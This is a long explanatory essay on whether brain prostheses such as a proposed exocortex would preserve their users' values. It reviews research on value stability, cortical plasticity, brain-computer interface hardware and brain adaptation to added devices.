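# Would Gradually Integrated Brain Prostheses Preserve Human Values?

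## What is claimed about brain prostheses and human values?

A neural prosthesis is a device that connects to the nervous system and replaces, supports or adds to a function of the brain. The cochlear implant, for example, turns sound into electrical pulses on the auditory nerve. Like nearly all existing devices, it makes up for something the body has lost or never had. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence have imagined a more ambitious device that would enlarge a healthy brain. Its owner would do part of their thinking with it, and it is an open question whether they would still care about the same things.

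Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) answered this question briefly in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a long survey of proposals for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) from doing catastrophic harm. AGI means AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Some proposals would enhance people so that they keep pace with AGI. Hans Moravec suggested transferring minds from brains to computers ("uploading"), Peter Turney suggested linking AGIs directly to human brains, and Ray Kurzweil expected a progression from brain-computer interfaces to tiny robots inside the brain and then to full uploading.

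Hugo de Garis objected to all mergers of brains and computers, arguing that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the combined mind would be almost the same as a pure AGI. Kurzweil, who favours connecting brains to computers, made the same argument and thought the connection would let people keep up with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that this depends on how one augments the brain. They thought one could in principle build an extension with "the same basic architecture as the original brain" and let the two gradually grow together. A person who extended their intelligence this way might remain roughly human-like and keep their original values. But people could also connect their brains to programs very unlike brains, and the original brain would then work substantially differently. Smaller differences might also be enough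 to produce "cyborg values" distinct from ordinary human ones. They took the term from Warwick (2003), who warned in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* that cyborgs might act against the interests of humanity.

The claim goes no further than this, and every part of it is hedged. The favourable case combines a brain-like architecture with gradual integration, so it leaves open which of the two is supposed to protect the person's values. The claim doesn't cover a brain-like part switched on all at once, or an alien program that a person grew into over twenty years. The remark about smaller differences also complicates the favourable case, because any extension that engineers could build would differ from cortex in some respects, and the passage gives no threshold below which the differences stop mattering.

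Elsewhere in the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the values a being is likely to adopt, or even can adopt, depend on its mental architecture. They cite evidence from humans. Therapy for psychopaths seems ineffective and may even make them more dangerous, though the survey also notes a more optimistic opinion, and most cult members eventually leave despite the indoctrination. These examples suggest that a mind's existing make-up limits what anyone can instil in it. But a psychopath's brain has the same basic architecture as anyone else's, at least in a coarse sense, so the first example also suggests that a shared architecture is not enough for shared values.

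### Neurons, electrodes and decoders

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons. When the total passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to the next neurons. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The junctions between them, called synapses, strengthen or weaken with experience, and much of learning seems to consist of these changes.

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and it handles much of perception, language, planning and deliberate movement. Several other structures lie beneath it. The thalamus passes signals to and from the cortex, and the basal ganglia help select actions and form habits. The amygdala has a large role in fear and other emotional learning, and the hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst and similar drives. Extending only the cortex would leave all of these structures in place, along with whatever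 they contribute to what a person wants.

Devices exchange signals with brain tissue through electrodes. A recording electrode picks up the small voltage changes that nearby neurons produce when they fire. A stimulating electrode passes a current that makes nearby neurons fire or disrupts their firing. A common research implant has only about a hundred needle-shaped electrodes, in an array smaller than a fingernail. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a system that reads brain activity into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or does both.

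A program called a decoder turns the signals that the electrodes pick up into words or movements. Suppose a paralysed man wants to move a cursor. Researchers ask him to imagine moving his hand left, right, up and down, and record how often each neuron fires during each attempt. They then fit a formula that predicts the intended movement from the firing rates. In the simplest case, the cursor's velocity is a weighted sum of those rates, and fitting the formula means finding the weights. The decoder then applies the formula many times a second.

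The same hardware can serve different purposes. Repair restores a function that the person lacks, as the cursor does for the paralysed man. Extension adds capacity that no human brain has. One example is the exocortex, a proposed artificial addition to the cortex that would be connected to it as closely as the brain's own parts are to each other. The electrodes can also just connect the brain to an outside program, such as a language model that receives a decoded question and returns an answer. Practically all the clinical evidence concerns repair, but the claim about values concerns extension and outside programs, so one has to take some care in applying the evidence to that claim.

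### Three senses of "values"

"Values" can refer to what moves a person, what they endorse on reflection, or what they act on. These usually agree closely enough that people don't need to specify which they mean, but they can differ. A surgeon might crave a drink every evening, believe on reflection that her patients and her children matter far more, and stay sober during the week only because the hospital tests her breath each morning. If the hospital dropped the test, she might drink on weeknights even though her cravings and convictions hadn't changed. A brain device could similarly change one of the three without changing the others.

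Each sense of "values" needs its own measure. Experimenters can estimate what motivates someone from how hard they will squeeze a handle, or how many times they will press a key, for a given reward. Evidence of what people do comes from spending records, diaries, and the reports of those who live with them.

Psychologists mostly measure what values people endorse with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes how these work. Schwartz originally proposed ten types of value: universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. They form a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types opposite, so power is opposite universalism and benevolence. In one questionnaire, people rate 57 value terms from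 −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar each is to themselves. In both, the important result is how a person ranks the values, since nearly everyone approves of nearly all of them to some degree.

A questionnaire can only record what people are able and willing to report, and Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research that found people are often unaware of their own values.

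### Keeping one's values, surviving, and being conscious

Whether a person's values survive augmentation is a separate question from whether the person does. An ambitious banker who has a religious conversion and gives his money away has new values, and his family may complain that they hardly know him, but he still owes his old debts and remembers his own childhood. On any everyday view he has survived. The opposite case takes some science fiction. If a machine scanned him on the morning before his conversion and built an exact duplicate, the duplicate would have all the banker's old values. It would not be the banker, who is still standing next to the scanner. (Philosophers disagree about what survival consists in, and some would describe the case differently.)

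Whether a prosthesis preserves consciousness is a separate question from whether it preserves values. A device might in principle reproduce every choice that the original brain tissue would have led to without having any experience, and a fully conscious person might wake from surgery with altered priorities. Sotala and Yampolskiy set aside both consciousness and personal identity because a population of uploads working to protect humanity against AGIs would be helpful even if its members lacked consciousness or were different individuals from the originals. But uploads or augmented people who had stopped caring about humanity would have no reason to protect it.

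### How much values change anyway

The claim needs a baseline because values also change during ordinary ageing, and it would be unfair to expect a prosthesis to preserve them better. The usual statistic is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's positions in a group at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position and 0 if the earlier and later orders are unrelated.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Rank-order stability over the twelve years averaged 0.44 across nine values, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction.

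Much of the gap between 0.44 and a perfect correlation is probably noise in the questionnaire, which measured two of the nine values with a single item each. The correlation between 2008 and 2009 was already only 0.53, and it is hard to believe that people's values changed that much in one year and then barely changed further in the next eleven. If nobody's values really changed during the first year, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a crude estimate of about 0.83 for the stability of the underlying values. That estimate may be too high, because the sample includes only the 24 per cent of the original panel who answered every time, and they may be steadier people than those who dropped out.

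Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, found higher figures in a younger group. Among 270 people aged 20 to 28, rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz’s Value Orientations*, which covers 25 adult samples, also reports moderate to high stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions.

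However, people's values do drift in a fairly regular direction. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels, one that followed peace activists for 18 years and one that followed the general population for 26 years. All the values they measured kept changing until about age 40. Concern for others, security and tradition rose, while the pursuit of power and achievement declined.

Personality traits, the habitual patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that psychologists measure separately from values, are a useful comparison because researchers have followed them for longer. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that values are nearly as stable as traits over three years. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of rank-order stability in 178,503 people, found that traits become more stable through early life, with little further increase after age 25. *Sixteen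 Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 Americans' answers with those they had given in high school fifty years earlier. Stability was 0.31 after correction for measurement error, and between 20 and 60 per cent of people, depending on the trait, had reliably changed. Because the study began in adolescence, it probably overstates how much a settled adult changes.

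An augmentation can reasonably be said to preserve someone's values if those values change no more than ordinary life and reflection would explain. Requiring no change at all would be too strict. To apply this definition, researchers would compare people who have the device with similar people who do not, over the same period and with the same questionnaire.

Rank-order stability would be a poor statistic for that comparison. If a device made every user care more about power by the same amount, their ranking would not change and the correlation would be 1. Average levels would reveal the shift, especially among thirty-year-olds, whose interest in power would be expected to fall. The pattern of change may also be informative. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four longitudinal studies in which, when one value became more important, compatible values tended to rise slightly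 and conflicting ones to fall. Power and benevolence conflict, so a device that raised both would produce a pattern rarely seen in ordinary life.

The test is much weaker for a single person because the normal range is so wide. Leijen and colleagues also correlated each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and at least one scored −0.97, an almost complete reversal. A score of 0.4 would be unremarkable in a patient twelve years after implantation. After only twelve weeks, the change would be harder to attribute to ordinary life, although some of it would still be noise. A score inside the normal range also doesn't show that the device had no influence. If "cyborg values" means values that a person holds because of the machine and would not have held without it, they could involve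 changes small enough to fall within that range, which is why the definition covers the cause of a change as well as its size.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's general account of "human values" implies a lower standard. They take these values to be neither static nor ideal, and they hope to secure some very basic ones, such as the avoidance of unnecessary suffering, the preservation of humanity and a ban on forced brain reprogramming. The converted banker easily meets that standard. The standard in the passage on brain extensions is stricter, since it concerns a person keeping their own original values. An augmented person could fail the stricter standard but meet the basic one, and that might well be enough to protect humanity from AGI.

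## How would a prosthesis built like the cortex become part of a brain?

A few years before the survey, Sotala and Valpola (2012) described the favourable kind of device, an exocortex, in more detail in *Coalescing Minds*. They proposed it mainly as a way of merging several people's minds, but it could also extend one person's brain or eventually take over most of its work.

Surgeons would first connect the device to the cortex through a very large number of links. Initially, each one's signals would be noise to the other. The brain and the device would gradually learn what each other's signals predicted, until they tended to represent the same object or thought at the same moment. Memories would spread into the device, and as the original tissue aged and died, the device would do more and more of the person's thinking.

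Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they skip many practical details. Their case depends on the cortex processing information in much the same way everywhere, the device being able to take part in attention, and the cortex being able to move knowledge between areas.

### One algorithm for the whole cortex

The adult cortex has areas that specialise in functions such as vision, hearing, touch and language. Sotala and Valpola argue that these areas all run variations on a single algorithm, a general procedure for finding patterns in whatever signals arrive, and that the visible differences between areas come mostly from tuning. If each area instead worked on its own principle, engineers would have to understand hundreds of principles before they could build an extension.

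Their best evidence comes from animals whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. (They describe the animals as kittens, but the best-known experiments used newborn ferrets.) Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe the ferret experiments in *Against cortical reorganisation*. On the ferrets' first day of life, researchers diverted fibres from the retina to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. In the adult ferrets, patches of auditory cortex responded selectively to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex normally do. The connections within the area had also come to resemble those of visual cortex, although the researchers had not altered them directly.

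A follow-up experiment tested whether the ferrets could use this arrangement. Researchers trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds and then destroyed the normal visual pathway. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights. They lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer think people have read too much into this experiment. The ferrets only had to detect a light, so it doesn't show that they used the cells that responded to angled lines. The two areas are also alike to begin with. Both receive signals from the thalamus in the same middle layer, amplify them through loops of excitatory cells and sharpen them through inhibition. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, lacks these features, and nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the visual signals had gone there. Mature areas differ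 in their molecules, their connections and the arrangement of their cells, and Makin and Krakauer think these differences together determine what each area does.

Sotala and Valpola also cite mice born with an extra gene for a light-sensitive pigment, which developed a form of colour vision that mice normally lack. This evidence again concerns a sense, and the mice had the new input from birth. So there is reasonable support for a common method in the sensory areas, but much less for one in the areas people use to deliberate and plan. Sotala and Valpola list it as an open question whether the algorithm is the same everywhere.

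### How the device would join in

Two pieces of cortex wouldn't become part of one mind just by sharing an algorithm. To explain how they could, Sotala and Valpola use biased competition, a theory of attention that Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed in 1995. Each cortical area receives its own main input, which often fits more than one interpretation. The interpretations compete, and signals from neighbouring areas bias the result. Suppose someone glimpses a brown shape behind a hedge. Their visual cortex might represent it as a dog or as a heap of leaves. If their auditory cortex is representing a bark, its signals favour the dog, and that interpretation wins. The visual cortex then sends signals that bias other areas towards the dog, and soon much of the cortex represents the same animal.

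On this theory, attention emerges from many such local contests. Computer simulations of the theory have reproduced several features of human attention. Sotala and Valpola connect it with findings about consciousness. A stimulus that activates its own area too weakly to influence neighbouring areas goes unnoticed, while one that sets off activity across the whole cortex can enter long-term memory.

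An exocortex would become part of this system if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with the cortex for either one to tip the balance in the other. Signals would have to travel both ways, because a device that only received them from the cortex would just record its activity, and one that only sent them would be more like a new sense organ.

Sotala and Valpola also point to people whose surgeons have cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain, usually to control epilepsy. They interpret the results as showing two separate conscious minds, which suggests that the cut connections had been joining the two halves into one mind. Researchers still dispute how divided these patients are, but each half of the brain loses access to much of what the other perceives.

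The signals that cortical areas exchange have no fixed meaning. Each area has to learn from experience which of its own inputs tend to accompany a given signal from a neighbour. For this reason Sotala and Valpola expect integration to take about as long as learning a new skill or recovering from a brain injury, which they put at days at the very least and more probably months or years. (Experiments in which animals and people learn to use an added device give some idea of what this involves.)

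This timescale bears on whether the 2015 claim relies on the brain-like architecture or on gradual integration. In the exocortex design, integration is gradual because of the architecture, not as an added precaution. The device can't have its full effect on the day surgeons switch it on, because neither it nor the brain has learned the connections yet.

The last step is moving memories. The hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, first stores many memories that later come to depend on the cortex, and people don't notice the change. Some mammals sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and Sotala and Valpola cite evidence that the half that slept can't access what happened in the meantime until both halves have been awake together. They infer that the cortex can already move memories around, and that people wouldn't feel anything in particular if a device did part of their thinking.

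Both examples involve parts of a brain that evolved to work together, so they are weak evidence about an artificial part. Sotala and Valpola also cite a 2007 case report in the *Lancet*, by Lionel Feuillet and colleagues, as a sign that the cortex can compensate for gradual loss. The patient was a French civil servant who led a fairly ordinary life even though fluid had pressed his brain into a thin layer against his skull. But doctors had first treated him for the condition when he was a baby, so his brain had probably been adapting since infancy. A seventy-year-old whose cortex was failing would have to start adapting much later in life.

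Sotala and Valpola say that even after a complete transfer, an exocortex alone could not replicate everything a brain does, and engineers would also have to replace the regions outside the cortex. They are not very worried about this because researchers were already working on prostheses for the hippocampus and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, but neither region is among those with the clearest role in what people want.

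### Can an adult's cortex change that much?

An exocortex user would be an adult, so it matters how far an adult's cortex can change. Many textbooks are encouraging on this point, partly because of studies of monkeys. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* recounts the most famous one, in which researchers examined a monkey that had lived without sensation from one arm. Across 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex, the area that had once responded to the arm now responded to the face. The researchers called this "massive cortical reorganization".

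Makin and Krakauer think that reorganisation in this strong sense does not happen at any age. It would require an area to receive a new kind of input and perform a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain, and the result would have to affect behaviour. They argue that each of the famous cases fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

Part of their explanation is that researchers typically draw brain maps by labeling each spot of cortex with whatever drives it most strongly. A spot that responds strongly to the hand and weakly to the face is labeled "hand". If the hand's signals disappear, the label changes to "face", and the face seems to have taken over the spot, even though the spot responded weakly to the face all along.

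A study of mice shows the same thing at the level of single cells. Researchers destroyed the patch of cortex that mainly handles one whisker. The number of cells in neighbouring patches that responded to that whisker did not increase, which suggests that those patches had not taken over the job. Cells that already responded to it responded more strongly, but only when the researchers plucked out all the other whiskers and the mouse had to rely on the one that remained.

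There is now some direct evidence from people. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues (2025) studied adults who were about to lose an arm. According to a short summary in *Pandora's Box*, they scanned three people before the amputation and for up to five years afterwards, and found that the brain's representation of the missing hand persisted. Three people is a very small sample, but comparing the same brain before and after is much more informative than comparing amputees with other people, as most earlier work had to do.

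The main reply concerns blindness. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that Makin and Krakauer's tests are reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that a strengthening of old inputs can explain all the findings. In people born blind, parts of the "visual" cortex respond more to sentences with more complicated grammar, and people with stronger responses do better on grammatical tasks. Other parts respond to arithmetic and are sensitive to how hard the problem is. It's hard to see this as a visual area doing its usual job with sound in place of light. But Xiao and colleagues don't claim that anyone has conclusively demonstrated a new computation.

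*Cross-modal neuroplasticity in partial hearing loss*, a 2025 review, adds that experiments have shown that such changes cause the sharper perception that can follow the loss of a sense. However, it describes the brain as strengthening existing functions and using resources that the lost sense has left idle, which is fairly close to Makin and Krakauer's position.

The evidence for adults is thinner. Xiao and colleagues report that responses to language and mathematics are stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults, although some other changes look similar in both groups. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* (2018) describes paralysed patients whose surgeons moved a tendon so that a muscle that used to bend the elbow would close the hand. Over the following months, the cortical activity associated with using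 the muscle appeared to move towards the hand area. The study had few patients and presents the result only as an indication. The patients may also have been using their existing hand area because they were now trying to grip things.

I would put less weight on this dispute for the early stages of an exocortex than for the later ones.

 

An exocortex needs existing brain areas to learn the meaning of some new inputs while continuing their old work. It doesn't need an adult's auditory cortex to start seeing. Makin and Krakauer agree that synapses strengthen and weaken throughout life. Most of the unusual flexibility could be in the device. Sotala and Valpola suggest adding fresh areas to it from time to time, or keeping enough of it as changeable as young cortex.

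Replacing an existing brain area is harder. If the area's function depends on its particular structure and connections, a general-purpose sheet of artificial cortex would have to acquire something equivalent before it could take over, and the person would need to keep the original tissue until then.

### Millions of connections

The corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, contains 200 to 250 million fibres. Sotala and Valpola guess that joining two minds would take a similar order of magnitude of connections, "probably at least millions", and they expect the same interface technology to work for an exocortex. In 2012, they cited an implant with 96 electrodes and cochlear implants with 16 to 22. They described the remaining problem as scaling up and improving existing techniques.

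The best-known implant today, Neuralink's N1, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. For 200 million fibres, that is about one channel per 195,000 fibres. Even one million channels would require nearly a thousand such implants.

The comparison is rough. One electrode can pick up several neurons, and nobody knows how many fibres two pieces of cortex need to work as one. But the callosum carries signals both ways, while the N1's threads are designed to read them. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a robot sewed the threads into the motor cortex of Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, in January 2024 so that he could move a cursor by thinking. Some of the threads pulled out of his brain in the following weeks, which left him with fewer working electrodes.

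Progress has also been slow by the standards of electronics. The 96-electrode implant that Sotala and Valpola cite dates from a 2006 paper. The number of electrodes rose about elevenfold in the 18 years between that paper and Arbaugh's operation, doubling roughly every five years. At that rate, a single implant would reach a million electrodes in the 2070s. This forecast is poor because it rests on two data points, and a new manufacturing method could easily upset it, but the gap is large enough that "scaling up" still requires solving many engineering problems.

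Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reported that only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BCI in a clinical trial, at least 21 of them with Neuralink's device.

Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, is meant to send signals into the brain. A camera would send images to an implant that stimulates the visual cortex and makes a blind person see spots of light. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* reported in November 2026 that Musk considered the engineering finished and was waiting for regulators. A month later, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reported that the first human implantation had not yet happened. Even if Blindsight works well, it will only deliver a picture to the brain, whereas biased competition requires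 a continual two-way exchange.

Merge Labs, which is funded by OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman, hopes to avoid electrodes. TASS's *Финансируемая OpenAI компания хочет «объединить» мозг и компьютер без чипа* quoted the company's website in January 2026 as promising to connect with neurons through molecules and carry information by ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. The company has raised $252 million but, as Infobae noted, has not announced what applications it intends to offer. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reported that the company's plans probably still involve hardware under the skull, and that solid results are realistically more than a decade away.

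Existing ultrasound methods detect neural activity indirectly, by measuring the increase in blood flow to active neurons. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives a resolution of about 100 micrometres, which is enough to distinguish small groups of neurons but not individual cells. The bigger problem is that blood flow lags one to two seconds behind neural activity. That delay is hundreds of times longer than the few milliseconds signals take to cross the corpus callosum, so a device that depended on blood flow would join each contest too late. Systems that both read and write with ultrasound are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Merge's molecules may be intended to avoid the delay, but the company would have to show that they do.

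### Living tissue and new wiring

Neurons make connections by themselves, so another approach is to extend the brain with living tissue. Organoids are small clumps of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, and some resemble developing human cortex. In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford reported transplanting human cortical organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The grafts grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere, received connections from the rats' neurons and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers.

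The group also trained some of the rats to lick a spout for water when a light activated the human cells. The graft's activity could therefore influence what a rat did, although it supplied only the cue. The rat's wish for water presumably came from the rest of its brain.

These rats were newborn, and their brains were still forming connections. In 2023, a group led by Isaac Chen at the University of Pennsylvania grafted human organoids into the injured visual cortex of adult rats. Some of the human neurons later responded to visual patterns shown to the rats. That result is more relevant to an adult patient, though responding to a pattern is far from normal vision.

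Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist who moved from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine to ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, has a much more ambitious plan. He wants to counter ageing by replacing the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, in stages. Surgeons would remove a small piece, replace it with young tissue, and wait for the new tissue to connect and take on functions before moving to the next. The programme he started at ARPA-H has the nearer goal of repairing damage such as that caused by a stroke.

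Living human cortex satisfies the condition of "the same basic architecture" better than any chip could, but new tissue would lack the person's history. An exocortex would also work alongside the old tissue for years before that tissue died, whereas Hébert's plan removes old tissue before its replacement has learned anything. Whatever the removed tissue contributed would have to exist elsewhere in the brain already, or move there beforehand. Hébert points to patients with slow-growing tumours, who sometimes keep abilities such as speech even though the tumour has destroyed the area that usually supports them. Makin and Krakauer's argument suggests a less hopeful explanation, that the surviving areas already did part of the job and could not have taken on an entirely new one.

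Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, proposes adding connections without adding any cortex. In *Prosthetic connectivity* he imagines electrodes that detect when neurons fire, linked by wire or radio to electrodes in a distant part of the brain that stimulate neurons there in response. No program would interpret the signal in between. He argues that limited space kept the brain from evolving more long fibres, which fill more than half of the cerebrum, and that wires could connect distant areas in less space.

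Adding significantly to the brain's existing long-range connections might take millions of electrodes, and Benson-Tilsen worries that installing them could kill too many neurons, perhaps a tenth of a per cent of those in the cortex. He thinks tens of thousands of electrodes might be enough to have a large effect if they linked areas that had almost no connection before. For example, he suggests sending signals from the prefrontal cortex to the visual cortex, so that a person might perceive patterns in their own thinking.

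He calls this pure speculation and recommends against trying it without much more study. Extensive animal trials would have to come first. He would then switch on only a few connections at a time in people, so that the brain could adapt and doctors could catch any problem while it was still small. This gradual approach should catch seizures or confusion, which are hard to miss. But a slight change in what someone cares about might go unnoticed, especially if the person was pleased with the result.

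The idea of a brain-like extension is also ambiguous when a prosthesis connects existing brain areas. Every neuron would belong to the original brain, but the areas could influence one another in a pattern no human has ever had. Preserving the basic architecture would have to mean preserving something about how areas influence one another, as well as the kind of tissue.

### What would the new part learn to want?

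The exocortex proposal plausibly explains how a device and a brain could come to process information together, but it explains much less about values. A general cortical algorithm is supposed to work on any kind of input, so knowing that a device runs one helps us very little in predicting what the device will end up favouring.

The way the device learns gives some reason for optimism. In its first months, an exocortex would learn mostly from its owner's brain, so it would tend to pick up her existing habits of thought. If she thought of her children whenever she considered moving abroad, the device would have many chances to learn that association and would then help to reinforce it.

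But the prosthesis would keep learning after that, and its design would let it influence which signals prevail in the rest of the cortex. Suppose it became very good at representing the professional benefits of a move but remained poor at representing how much the children would miss their friends. The benefits would then draw her attention more often. She might make different choices as a result, and in time endorse different ones, even though no part of the system had malfunctioned. She might not feel anything odd, either, if Sotala and Valpola are right that people are unaware of where their thinking takes place.

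Sotala and Valpola hope that people will be able to copy memories and skills to one another without also copying desires and preferences, but they list whether this is possible as an open question. Such a separation would be convenient for sharing knowledge, but dangerous for someone whose mind was moving into an exocortex as their brain aged, because their memories might transfer without their values.

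## How does a brain change when it learns to use an added device?

Nobody has built an exocortex, so Sotala and Valpola could only estimate how long one would take to integrate. But researchers have recorded what happens when a brain learns to use much simpler devices. The most tightly controlled experiments involve monkeys that steer a cursor through an implant in the motor cortex, the area that directs deliberate movement. The experimenters write the decoder, which translates brain activity into cursor movement, so they know exactly which activity would bring the cursor to its target and can check whether the monkey produces it.

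### Old patterns first, new ones later

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, trained two rhesus monkeys to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets around it. Each day they recorded signals from between 85 and 91 electrodes. Some signals tended to rise together, while others tended to fall as those rose. About ten such patterns of joint activity described most of the coordinated variation. Sadtler and colleagues use the term "intrinsic manifold" for the range of activity that these patterns can combine to produce, and they presume that it reflects how the neurons connect to one another.

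Their decoder converted the neurons' firing rates (*u*) into the strengths of the ten patterns (*z*), then converted those strengths into the cursor's velocity (*v*). Leaving out some smoothing, it computed *z* = *Lu* and then *v* = *Bz*, where *L* and *B* are tables of weights. Once a monkey could control the cursor well, the researchers changed one of the tables without warning. Changing *B* kept the familiar patterns but changed the direction in which each one moved the cursor (a within-manifold change). Changing *L* made the decoder depend on combinations of activity that the monkey's neurons did not normally produce (an outside-manifold change).

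In a simplified example, two neurons' activity always rises and falls together, and the cursor goes right when both rise. After a within-manifold change, the cursor might go left when both rise, and the monkey only has to relearn which way each pattern moves it. After an outside-manifold change, the cursor might go right only when one neuron's activity rises while the other's falls, which this pair has never done. In a statement from NICHD, a US government health institute, Sadtler compared the monkeys' task to using a computer mouse that someone has turned upside down, except that the mouse is inside the brain.

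The monkeys had 400 or 600 attempts to adapt. In 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, they generally regained good control. In 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes, their control stayed poor. When the researchers then restored the original decoder, the monkeys were briefly worse with it after a within-manifold change, as people are after taking off distorting glasses. They showed no such after-effect following an outside-manifold change, which again suggests that they had learned little. The researchers had chosen the changes so that both kinds disrupted control equally at the start and required similar adjustments from individual neurons, so the size of the changes does not explain why the monkeys adapted better to one kind than the other.

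Even successful learning was quite limited. Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by neural reassociation*, analysed 48 sessions with within-manifold changes in three monkeys. The monkeys kept nearly the same repertoire of patterns but attached them to different intentions, so a pattern once produced when aiming up might now serve for aiming left. The best response would have been to produce new patterns, still inside the manifold, that suited the new decoder. Reusing old patterns left the monkeys slower than before the change. In one session, the time needed to reach a target rose from 0.88 seconds to 3.73 when the decoder changed, and fell only to 1.88 after learning.

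These sessions lasted an hour or two. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) gave monkeys much more time with a decoder that required neural activity outside their existing repertoire. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes several practice sessions with some coaching. After about a week, the animal could control the cursor. The recordings contained new patterns of activity, and these patterns moved the cursor. Steven Chase, one of the researchers, thinks that extended practice builds new connections between neurons. That is plausible, but the electrodes recorded only firing, so the new connections are an inference.

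In these experiments, the brain first controlled a new device by reusing existing patterns of activity for new purposes, and it formed new patterns only with days of practice. If people adapted to an exocortex in the same way, the first weeks would be a poor guide to later years, because the owner would still be using her old patterns and a reassuring test could miss changes that begin once new ones form. This is a long extrapolation from about ninety electrodes in an area that controls movement. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that similar limits might govern cognitive processes, including creativity.

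Learning a new device also altered the brain activity that monkeys used for an old one. In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (Losey, Hennig and colleagues, 2024), three monkeys used a familiar decoder, learned a new one, and then returned to the familiar one. Their performance with it soon recovered, but their brain activity remained shifted in a way that would have moved the cursor more accurately under the new decoder. Most of the shift was in aspects of the activity that the familiar decoder did not use, so it did not impair their performance.

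Losey and colleagues see this as a possible way for the brain to store several skills without interference, so it may be entirely harmless. But it makes it harder to confirm from someone's behaviour that a prosthesis has left them unchanged. An augmented person might make all her usual choices in the usual way even though the brain activity behind them had changed, and the difference might only appear in a situation she had not met before.

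### An extra thumb

The monkeys' brains had to learn an artificial link between neurons and a screen. People can also add a body part without surgery. The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a robotic finger that attaches to the little-finger side of the right hand. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes, using one toe to bend and straighten it and the other to move it from side to side. The brain's signals all travel through the body's own nerves and muscles.

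In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (2021), Kieliba, Clode and colleagues tested how this affects the brain's representation of the natural hand. Twenty people trained with the Third Thumb over five days, partly in the laboratory and partly in daily life. Another 10 trained similarly with a thumb that did not move. The people with the working thumb became good at tasks that normally need two hands, and could still use it while doing mental arithmetic or wearing a blindfold.

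Before and after training, the participants moved their natural fingers one at a time while the researchers scanned their brains. Each finger normally produces its own pattern of activity in the hand area of the cortex. After training, these patterns were more alike for the hand that had worn the thumb. The patterns partly reflect which fingers people tend to use together, so a likely reason is that the participants had spent five days moving their fingers in unusual combinations.

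In a report quoted by Inverse, Kieliba contrasts this with the stability of the hand's representation after amputation and calls a change within five days "not trivial to us". The change is compatible with the case against reorganisation made by Tamar Makin, who led the research, because the hand area was still performing hand functions. The change may also be temporary. When some participants were scanned again about a week after they had stopped using the thumb, it had subsided.

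Later studies have looked more at how people learn to control the thumb than at what it does to the brain. *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* reports a test with nearly 600 visitors, aged 3 to 96, at a public exhibition in 2022. About 98 per cent could move objects with the thumb within a minute. Their brains can hardly have changed much in that time, so ease of use is a poor sign of how far the brain has adapted to a device.

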